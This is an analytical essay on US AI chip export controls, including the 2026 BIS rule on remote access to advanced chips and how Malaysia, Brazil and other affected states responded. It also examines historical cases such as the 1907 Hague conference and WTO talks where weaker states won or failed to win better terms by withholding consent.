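In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted certain security conditions. In practice, the rule sorted states into three groups.

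The United States and eighteen close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. States under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland. Each of these countries could import up to 790 million units of computing power under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap, and specially approved data-centre companies could exceed it. A government could roughly double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American ones.

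The scheme also limited where American cloud companies could build. To qualify for the broadest approval, a company had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. A government in that group could therefore do everything Washington asked and still be unable to get more computing power from an American company that had reached its limit there.

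Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the protesters had a vote or a veto, so outsiders can sometimes stop a rule without one. But the loudest protesters were Nvidia and rich governments, and a complaint from Indonesia alone would probably have had less effect.

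### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new rule has no tiers or national caps. It adds a licence requirement for five countries and a control on data centres anywhere in the world.

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than others to let chips be diverted to China. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to these countries, or transfers such chips within them, now needs a licence. An exception applies if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment. According to the National Law Review briefing, BIS will base licence decisions partly on how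 effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Thai company's application may therefore depend partly on its government's relations with Washington.

The control on data centres covers rented computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on chips in other countries, which BIS had not clearly forbidden until now. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and the states under American arms embargoes. China is the main target, but the list also includes Libya and Sudan, even though Sudanese companies are not expected to train an advanced model.

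BIS sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. The limit of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750.

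A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by the standards of the leading developers. At 40 per cent of their rated speed in the sixteen-bit arithmetic long common in training, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. One good reason to set the chip limit so low is that a customer could otherwise gather a large total by renting from many unconnected operators. But the limit also catches plenty of ordinary cloud business unrelated to frontier models.

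Suppose that a company in Maravia, the small fictional state from the earlier examples, bought 2,000 H100s when it needed no licence. It rents 700 of them to a firm whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Those 700 total 11,082,400 TPP, which is under the limit. A year later the customer wants 100 more, and the Maravian company supplies them from a second site that shares workloads with the first. BIS counts linked sites together, so the total is now 12,665,600 TPP. The Maravian company therefore needs an American licence, even though neither party to the contract is American, the chips are in Maravia, and the contract may be legal under Maravian law. If the customer used the capacity only to rank products or videos for its users, the Maravian company could claim an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", but only after filing with BIS.

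BIS has no inspectors with powers in Maravia, but it mostly does not need them, because it can restrict what data centres buy next. Exporters must keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them, and a data centre that will not answer may find no one willing to sell to it. Data centres that were already serving large customers from listed countries have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face what BIS calls future export restrictions. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the American export control system, and blacklisting of the foreign companies involved.

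American lawyers doubt that BIS has all the authority it claims. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law-firm alert, infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a new statute. BIS now holds that its October 2023 rule, which restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that read the old rule more narrowly to turn themselves in. An operator in Johor that followed American advice in 2024 may therefore find that it broke American law.

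### What the five governments did

Malaysia has the most at stake, having drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS announced the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with it, and he also asked Washington exactly what it required. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer. A week later, the second finance minister said more bluntly that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

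Malaysia's trade pact with the United States has a clause on alignment with American export controls (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). This left Malaysia with less room to protest than a state that had made no such commitment. Malaysia consented to the clause in the legal sense, but the United States was threatening tariffs during the negotiation.

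Malaysian officials then lacked the information to enforce the curbs. On 1 December Johari told parliament that they did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the Americans for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS will soon know more than he does, because its monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies must name the parties, product, quantity and date. No voting rule can solve a government's dependence on another state for information about its own data centres.

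Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies in the data-centre business, initially fell, each losing more than 19 per cent at their lowest point on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The effect on the whole economy looks modest. The Straits Times cites a worst case from CIMB, a Malaysian bank, in which six months of disruption and postponing a quarter of construction would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. The government expects growth of about 5 per cent in 2026.

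Singapore's ministries were equally restrained. EconoTimes reports that they said they were talking to affected companies, discussing the rule's scope with the Americans, and exploring what they called trusted access for Singaporean companies. Such access would be a national exception and would not help companies in Bangkok or Jakarta.

CIMB expects Indonesia and Thailand to lose less than Malaysia, but Indonesian and Thai companies still have to apply for licences that nearby American-owned competitors do not need. Because BIS will weigh each country's own controls, both governments have a reason to control chips on Washington's behalf, whether or not they agree with the rule.

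Brazil is the only one of the five countries outside a region full of data centres that serve Chinese customers. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) finds no explanation in the rule for Brazil's inclusion. It suggests that the most likely cause is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans a large data centre. If that guess is right, the whole country needs licences because of one customer at one site, even though the worldwide control on data centres would have covered that customer anyway.

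The Brazilian government set up a task force to measure the damage from US restrictions on chip sales, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Officials told reporters that Brazil might negotiate or contest the restrictions, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* found that they were not greatly alarmed. They acknowledged that the United States broadly controls the supply of these chips and so has great influence over who gets them.

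### What developing countries object to

One complaint is that these states have no voice. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting in July that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how the world governs AI. It argued that discussions are legitimate only if the Global South can participate substantively and has an equal voice. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for money for infrastructure, mandatory sharing of technology, and rules that are compatible without being identical, but it does not ask for a veto.

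The complaint is accurate for export controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used a 2018 law to put the November rule into force without prior notice or comment. Anyone may send comments until 19 January 2027, so the government of Indonesia, a country of some 280 million people, has the same formal standing as a chip dealer in Texas.

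The second complaint is about unequal treatment, which angers local companies more than governments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply case by case and wait. According to Exame, ABES, the Brazilian software industry's association, says this could create unequal conditions of competition. Delay alone could put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage, because a customer choosing between two providers will not wait months to learn whether one of them can get its hardware.

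The treatment of other countries makes the grievance worse. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of some chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November rule keeps that easing for certain less powerful chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). For those chips, Chinese and Brazilian buyers now face the same standard on paper, although Brazil is on the list because of China. Chinese buyers should still expect refusal for more powerful chips. The United Arab Emirates, which negotiated its own terms in July 2026, has a presumption of approval.

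Another effect is lost development. SAIIA puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at about 1 per cent, and says that most of it runs models rather than training them. A right to build AI is of little use to a country that starts so far behind if it cannot get the machines. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the new licences could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that it has encouraged with tax breaks. The rule also covers chip design. A company in Penang or Campinas that designs an advanced chip and sends it to a foreign factory now generally needs BIS to recognize it as an approved or authorized designer, which makes it harder to escape the dependence by building an alternative.

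The evidence on the size of the loss is mixed. CIMB's estimate for Malaysia is small partly because, as the second finance minister pointed out, Western companies own most of the large data centres there, and American ones can use the exception. Locally owned firms may therefore fall behind without any visible effect on growth figures. Elsewhere, electricity may be a bigger obstacle than chips. According to SAIIA, Kenya put a billion-dollar data centre on hold in May 2026 because it would have needed about a third of the country's generating capacity.

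The complaint closest to the republican idea of domination is that states depend on technology a foreign government can cut off at will. SAIIA calls the sovereignty of most BRICS countries "rented", since their data laws and strategies rely on machines that others own or control. It grants that Chinese open-weight models have reduced one part of this dependence, because anyone can download and keep them. The US government cannot switch off a copy already on a Malaysian server, but that copy still needs chips to run.

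BIS cannot use export law to stop an installed chip from running, so "switched off" is an overstatement. It can refuse replacements, spare parts and next-generation chips, and this will gradually take effect because AI hardware becomes outdated within a few years. The November rule adds a faster threat, since a change of customer can now put an operator in breach immediately.

*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports a broader complaint, made jointly by two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". The networks object that the South supplies labour, minerals, land and water while a few corporations control the computing power, and they want a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. A veto for their governments would address only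 part of this complaint, because it is directed at companies as much as at states. The networks also want a moratorium on AI systems that some of their governments buy, such as remote biometric recognition and spyware.

### An older quarrel over supplier clubs

Developing countries made similar complaints about nuclear technology half a century ago. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then began to meet in London, without their customers, and agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Similar groups followed for chemical and biological materials in 1985, for missile technology in 1987, and for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses in 1996. Members decide by consensus, and states outside the groups have no say, though the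 conditions mostly affect them.

The outsiders had a good legal argument in the nuclear case. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognized a right to peaceful nuclear energy and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials. Many of those states had kept their promise and saw the new conditions as a one-sided change to the bargain. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain comparable clauses, but no such treaty covers chips. Developing countries have given up nothing in exchange for a promise of computing power, so they can call the controls unfair but cannot hold the exporters to any general promise.

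In December 2021 the General Assembly took up the old complaint in a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The Assembly expressed concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and urged states to promote cooperation in technology for peaceful purposes without prejudice to their non-proliferation duties. The resolution passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The votes in favour fell well short of half the membership, so the resolution cannot be taken to represent the view of the whole Global South. It also does not oblige anyone to sell.

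China, the main target of American technology controls, proposed that resolution, and Chinese companies would gain the most if exporters followed it. China is also a member of the South Centre, and it proposed the Shanghai organization in language about equal rights for all countries. Lean repeats that language, contrasting China's vision of shared benefits with American deregulation, but does not discuss how China behaves as a supplier. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. In October 2025 it announced that even some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need Chinese licences, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology. It suspended the measure a month later under a truce with Washington.

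The complaint can still be true. Developing countries were making it before China had any advanced technology to lose, and some of their own writers are wary of China. SAIIA says that the Shanghai body positions Beijing as a rule-maker, and warns that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best models. A government that replaces American hardware with Chinese hardware still depends on a foreign supplier.

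### What the exporters can answer

The United States can reply that nobody has a right to its chips, since international law generally leaves a state free to restrict its own exports. That is a fairly good defence of the licences for the five countries, but a weaker one of the control on data centres, under which a foreign company may need American permission to use equipment it already owns to provide a service to another foreign company.

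A better reply is that chips do get diverted. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. Earlier that year prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about the final users of servers that may have contained such chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of helping to divert chips to China. This is still an allegation, though The Straits Times says the United States has blacklisted several of the company's affiliates.

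Renting chips is a separate issue from smuggling them, and probably a larger one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. Local demand does not easily explain Southeast Asia's role in this trade. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. If the original controls on China are justified, a rule that ignored rented chips would leave a large gap in them. But most of this renting was lawful as BIS then applied its rules, so it does not show that the host governments did anything wrong.

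The exception for American companies also has a reason, since BIS can subpoena, fine or prosecute a company based in Seattle far more easily than one in Surabaya. Still, the Texas case shows that an American address doesn't guarantee compliance. If control over the chips were the only aim, BIS could offer the same exception to any company that accepted audits and monthly reports, whatever its nationality. Singapore seems to be asking for something like this in its search for trusted access.

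Some developing countries also help to set the rules or benefit from them. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for others. India spent decades denouncing the supplier clubs and has since joined three of them, as well as the American-led chip coalition Pax Silica. The Emirates benefits more from its special terms while its neighbours lack them. Investors who find Johor too uncertain may build their next data centre in the Philippines or India, which are not among the five. Governments that gain from restrictions on others have little reason to join a common protest and some reason to hope that the rule stays.

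## Have weaker states gained anything by withholding consent?

Brazil and Malaysia had no treaty to refuse when the United States tightened its chip controls. Where governments do negotiate a common text, weaker states may win better terms by refusing it, and the case for a veto relies on examples of this. The best known come from the 1907 Hague peace conference, the trade talks of 2003 and 2014, and the climate talks of 2009 and 2010. These examples can show how a refusal works but not how often it succeeds, because they are famous for being dramatic. Historians rarely notice a delegate who objects in committee and gets nothing. They also miss clauses that drafters left out because they expected an objection, so the famous cases could overstate or understate how often refusal works.

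### A court without a way to choose its judges

Forty-four states met in The Hague in 1907 to discuss the laws of war and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in 1899, was little more than a list of names from which the parties to a dispute could pick arbitrators. The United States, Germany and Britain proposed a standing court of seventeen judges. Eight great powers would each have a judge on the bench for the court's whole twelve-year term. The other states would take turns in the remaining seats, for shorter periods that depended on their supposed importance.

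Ruy Barbosa, who led Brazil's delegation, opposed this plan and wanted every state to appoint a judge on equal terms. According to the legal scholar Obregón, he argued that the plan violated equality by writing the world's hierarchy into an institution, and that it would lead to deadlock and an arms race. In a speech excerpted in Fundação Alexandre de Gusmão's *Rui Barbosa*, he compared a state secure in its legal equality to "a free citizen within his house walls". Most of the smaller states agreed with him, but the great powers thought a court of forty-four judges unworkable. The American delegate Joseph Choate then suggested electing the judges, but that also failed. The conference approved the rest of the draft and recommended that states adopt it once they had agreed how to choose the judges. They still had not agreed when war broke out in 1914.

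The League of Nations solved the problem in 1920. A committee of jurists, working from a plan by the American Elihu Root and the British judge Lord Phillimore, proposed that the League's Council and Assembly elect the judges concurrently, with an absolute majority required in each. The great powers had permanent seats on the Council, while every member had one vote in the Assembly, so neither group could fill the bench alone. The first election, in 1921, chose eleven judges for the Permanent Court of International Justice, which later decided the *Lotus* case. Five came from Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the other six from Brazil, Cuba, Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. The Brazilian was Barbosa himself, as the American jurist James Brown Scott recalled in an obituary, *Ruy Barbosa*.

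The smaller states therefore did better than they would have under the 1907 plan, though not on Barbosa's terms. They gave up their claim to a judge each, while the great powers gave up guaranteed seats. The smaller states' refusal helped keep the original hierarchy out of the law. But the solution also required two political bodies to elect the judges, and no such bodies existed in 1907.

Withholding consent left states without a standing court for about fourteen years. Barbosa's own allies were among those who lost out, because Latin American governments had been eager to have one. The loss was probably modest, since the proposed court could have heard only disputes that both sides had agreed to submit, and states could still go to arbitration.

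Brazil gained something sooner. In a 2024 article whose abstract appears on the blog Diplomatizzando, Lars Janssen argues that Brazil called for equality to raise its status, not out of ideological commitment. The strategy made Barbosa the leader of a Latin American coalition and improved Brazil's relations even with the United States, its main opponent at the conference.

### Cancún and the Singapore issues

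The WTO makes decisions by consensus. In 2001 its members launched a round of negotiations in Doha and left four subjects for later. These were foreign investment, competition policy, openness in government purchasing, and trade facilitation, which means simpler and faster customs procedures. Diplomats called them the Singapore issues, after the 1996 conference that put them on the agenda. The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted rules on all four. India had insisted in Doha that negotiations on them could begin only by "explicit consensus", so silence would not count as agreement.

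When ministers met in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003, India, Malaysia and a large group of African, Caribbean and least-developed countries refused to start negotiating four new agreements. Many of these countries lacked the officials to negotiate and enforce them. They also feared that investment rules would stop them from favouring local firms, and they wanted rich countries to cut farm subsidies first. On the last day the EU offered to drop investment and competition, but African ministers would not accept the remaining two subjects and South Korea still wanted all four. The chairman closed the conference without a deal.

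Ten months later, WTO members dropped investment, competition and government purchasing from the round. They began negotiating on trade facilitation alone, on the understanding that poor countries would have to carry out the new duties only as they acquired the means. This is the clearest gain among the famous cases, because the three dropped subjects were among those the refusing states had objected to.

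Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, some of the poorest countries at Cancún, got nothing. They had asked for an end to the cotton subsidies that lowered the price their farmers received, and the talks collapsed without an answer. The refusal is not to blame for everything that followed, since American cotton growers had powerful allies in Congress. But the request is still open, and African campaigners quoted in SEATINI Uganda's *African CSOs Reflections on MC14* (2026) complained that the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026 had again discarded the discussion of cotton.

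### India's price for faster customs

The trade facilitation talks produced an agreement in Bali in December 2013. WTO members had until 31 July 2014 to adopt a protocol adding it to WTO law. India's new government refused, with support from Cuba, Venezuela and Bolivia. It wanted protection for its programme of buying grain from farmers at a guaranteed price and storing it to feed the poor. It had no great objection to faster customs procedures.

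WTO rules can count a government's purchases of crops at a guaranteed price as a subsidy even when that price is below the market price. The subsidy is calculated as the difference between the guaranteed price and a fixed reference price, which for India dates from 1986–88, multiplied by the amount of the crop that is eligible. For most developing countries, it may not exceed 10 per cent of the crop's value. If a government guarantees $300 a tonne for rice when the reference price is $200 and the market price is $400, the subsidy is counted as $100 a tonne, although farmers could earn more on the market. For a harvest of 10 million tonnes, all of it eligible, that comes to $1 billion. The harvest is worth $4 billion at the market price, so the limit is $400 million and the government is in breach.

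In Bali, members had promised not to bring legal cases against existing programmes of this kind while they looked for a permanent solution, which they hoped to find by 2017. India feared that the promise would lapse in 2017 even if members had not found one. After four months of deadlock, India settled the matter with the United States, and in November 2014 the WTO's members confirmed that the promise would last until they adopted a permanent solution. They approved the customs protocol on the same day. It came into force in 2017, and the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that members are finishing their second review of the agreement.

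India thus won a real concession and lost little. But traders everywhere waited four months longer for the protocol, including those in landlocked developing countries, where border delays do the most damage. The promise covers only programmes that existed in 2013, so a poor country that wanted to start one later gained nothing. Rice exporters such as Pakistan and Thailand worried that subsidised Indian grain would end up on the world market. India is still waiting for the permanent solution, which its commerce department called "critical" in March 2026 (Nandi, *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum*). The ministerial conference that month ended without any decision on agriculture, according to Kanth (2026), in *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues; IFDA bid blocked*.

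### Two objections in the climate talks

The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. Since their first conference they have applied draft rules of procedure, except for draft rule 42, which covers voting. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its sixteenth session* (2011) records that they failed again to settle the matter in 2010.

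In Copenhagen in December 2009, major economies and representatives of regional groups drafted a political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to submit their own emissions pledges, and promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela opposed its adoption by the full conference, objecting that a few governments had written it behind closed doors. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, also thought 2°C of warming was too much. The conference only "took note" of the Accord, acknowledging the text without adopting it.

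Blocking formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord had less effect than the refusing states hoped. Governments could still register their support individually, and within a year more than 140 had done so and more than 80 had submitted emission targets or other actions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). The next conference, in Cancún in 2010, moved the Accord's provisions on emissions into a UN decision, according to The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun*. C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun* reports that the conference also took the first steps towards the Green Climate Fund that the Accord had promised. The refusal delayed formal approval by a year and probably encouraged the Mexican hosts to run a more open negotiation. Poor states that had wanted the Accord adopted had to wait longer for the fund, as did some of the states that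 had blocked it.

Bolivia objected again in Cancún, this time alone. In *Why we said 'No' to the Cancun text*, published in Third World Resurgence, its government argued that the text could allow more than 4°C of warming and that measures should count as a success only if they cut emissions enough. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that the issues had been under discussion for years, promised to record Bolivia's position, and declared the decision adopted. Raman, in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, called this an adoption without consensus.

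The delegates disagreed about what consensus meant. According to Third World Network, Bolivia's ambassador Pablo Solón understood it in the usual way, as the absence of any explicit objection. Espinosa held that it did not mean unanimity or give any party a veto. Todd Stern, the American envoy, suggested that the talks had in practice worked by "general agreement". Solón had the better legal argument, but a veto under consensus works only if the chair respects it or other delegations insist on it, and no other delegation did. Bolivia kept its right to withhold consent to a treaty, and most parties that discussed the question in Cancún did not consider such conference decisions legally binding.

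The argument in Cancún over voting also complicates the idea that weaker states benefit from consensus. Papua New Guinea wanted to allow a vote "when all else fails" and complained that a minority was holding up progress, while Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia defended consensus. A country threatened by rising seas may have good reason to want a majority vote that an oil exporter has equally good reason to prevent.

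### The investment pact that India blocked

In the dispute over the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, a developing country is using its veto mainly against other developing countries. Seventy WTO members began work on the agreement in 2017, and 131 of the WTO's 166 members now participate. The participants include 94 developing economies, 29 of them least-developed countries, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026).

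Jose's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* describes an agreement that would require governments to publish their rules on foreign investment, simplify applications and cooperate with one another. The agreement does not open markets, protect investors' property or let investors sue governments. Developing countries may make particular duties conditional on receiving technical help, an arrangement borrowed from the Trade Facilitation Agreement.

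The investment pact would bind only the states that join. Its participants want to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement, which contains treaties among some of the members, but adding it requires a consensus of all members. Their twelve requests since 2024 have all failed, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). India, South Africa and Türkiye objected at first. South Africa dropped its opposition in December 2025 and Türkiye on 26 March 2026, at the opening of the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, according to IELP Blog's *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision* (2026). Two days later India alone blocked the agreement. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that India had shown "the courage to stand alone", according to Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework*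 (2026).

The participants claim that 165 of the 166 members backed them, in a press release carried by Zawya, *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement*. That may overstate the enthusiasm, because the WTO's account of the session, carried by EIN Presswire as *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*, says about 60 delegations spoke in favour and one minister spoke against. Most of the others presumably kept quiet. Still, nobody joined India in objecting.

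India's reasons go back partly to Cancún. It argues that members decided against investment rules when they dropped the Singapore issues, and that no subgroup may revive them without the full membership's permission. It also fears that more agreements among subgroups would distract from unfinished business such as farm trade. *Investment Facilitation for Development at WTO*, a paper from a policy institute in New Delhi, argues that the agreement's procedural duties turn domestic regulatory practices into international commitments. Jayant Dasgupta, a former Indian ambassador to the WTO, warns in The New Indian Express (*China’s investment facilitation pact at WTO may pose systemic risks, caution experts*) that the participants could later add a right for investors to sue governments.

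The agreement would not bind India without its consent, so India's veto protects it only from indirect effects, such as a bad precedent or a shift in the WTO's agenda. These may be serious, but other developing countries have weighed the same risks and want the agreement anyway. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may be seeking leverage in other disputes. If so, the veto had won it no visible leverage at the Yaoundé conference, which also failed to settle India's demand on food stocks.

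It is hard to say how much the other countries have lost. The participants cite research estimating that the agreement would raise foreign investment by at least 9.1 per cent and world output by almost 1 per cent over ten years. Jose is more cautious, because investors care more about markets, resources and skilled workers than about paperwork, especially in the poorest countries. In St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal criticise India for blocking reforms it has already made at home. This suggests that a government can publish its investment rules without waiting for a treaty, although a treaty adds a binding promise that investors may trust more. World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes that leaving the agreement outside WTO law makes it harder to enforce and leaves open whether the participants will set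 up a fund to help poor countries carry it out.

The participants in the investment facilitation agreement have not given up. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced in *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement* that they had begun to bring it into force, though in their joint press release the participants said only that they were exploring practical ways to do so. The members behind a separate agreement on electronic commerce, also stuck for lack of consensus, have gone further and made interim arrangements. But the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning that agreement's status at the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the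 American and European delegations were still arguing over whether the WTO's director-general should have accepted the deposit of the text.

On 16 September 2026, India circulated principles for safeguards that would govern any agreement among a subgroup. Experts disagree over whether it is softening its position or only wants to look conciliatory. A month later, the African, Caribbean and Pacific group presented its own paper, much of which India could have written, according to Trade β Blog. Forty of the group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement. India's refusal may therefore lead to general limits on subgroup agreements that many developing countries would welcome, but this would not compensate the countries that wanted the investment agreement for the years of waiting.

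### What the gains had in common

| Case | Who refused | Could the others go ahead anyway? | What the refusing states gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| World court, 1907 | Brazil and most smaller states | Not with a court for the whole world | No guaranteed seats for great powers |
| Singapore issues, 2003 | A large group of developing countries | Not inside the WTO | Three of the four subjects dropped |
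| Trade facilitation, 2014 | India and a few allies | Only by leaving India out | Longer protection for food stocks |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Six states | Yes, through individual pledges | A year's delay and a more open process |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Bolivia | Yes, because the president overruled it | A note in the record |
| Investment agreement, 2024–26 | India, at first with two others | Yes, but outside WTO law | Nothing firm so far |

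The clear gains came when the other side badly wanted something it could not easily get elsewhere. The great powers wanted a court that all states would use. The EU wanted a trade round, and the United States wanted faster customs in a market as large as India's. Weaker states also did better when the other side could meet their demands. Extending a promise not to sue over food stocks required no new money, and dropping three subjects only shortened the agenda. Bolivia's demand for much deeper emission cuts would have required rich countries to change their energy policies, which no negotiator there could grant immediately.

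India's two refusals are useful to compare because the country and the consensus rule were the same in both. In 2014 India held up an agreement in which its own participation mattered, and it said what it wanted in return. In 2026 it held up an agreement that it did not intend to join, so its refusal keeps the agreement out of the WTO's legal framework but does not cost the participants a member. India is also asking them to accept a general principle about how the WTO should work, which is harder to bargain over than a single concession. The later dispute is still open, and a refusal that seems to have gained nothing after two years may still produce something within five.

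Coalitions seem to have mattered more than the veto in The Hague and in the fight over the Singapore issues. A veto would have let any one of the refusing states stop the talks, but so many refused that they could have won under a less demanding rule. If the WTO had required a three-quarters majority instead of consensus, 37 of its 146 members could have blocked the Singapore issues in 2003, and the African members alone numbered about forty. The same rule would have let the investment agreement through in 2026, when it had 131 participants and would have needed 125 votes. Members might have voted differently from how they negotiated, and rich countries can put pressure on individual delegations, but the refusing states of 2003 seem to have been numerous enough not to need a veto each.

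India's success in 2014 is the exception, because India would have lost any vote. It is the best evidence in these cases that a single state's veto can win better terms, but India had more than a billion people and a market that exporters wanted. Bolivia, the only small state in these cases that tried to win better terms alone, was overruled.

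## Can a weaker state afford to refuse, and would refusal stop an AI power?

India got its way on food stocks in 2014 because the United States wanted faster customs clearance in a market of India's size. Most weaker states have less to bargain with. If they refuse, an AI power can press them to agree by threatening their trade or chip supply or by offering money, or it can leave the forum where they hold a veto and do what it wanted elsewhere. A government that expects to be bypassed is also easier to press, because it has little to gain by holding out.

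### When joining leaves a state worse off

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some governments that voluntarily join an agreement are worse off than before it existed, and stay because leaving would be even worse. This contradicts the usual assumption that governments that join voluntarily expect to be better off. The members that gain have what Gruber called go-it-alone power. They would benefit even if the losers stayed out, so they can proceed without them, and once they do, the losers can't return to the situation before the agreement.

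Suppose the AI powers plan a bloc whose members share chips and cloud computing and apply the same export controls. Maravia, the small fictional state from the earlier examples, currently does reasonably well by buying from whoever will sell.

| Outcome | Value to the AI powers | Value to Maravia |
|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are | 5 | 5 |
| The AI powers go ahead and Maravia stays out | 7 | 2 |
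| The AI powers go ahead and Maravia joins | 8 | 3 |

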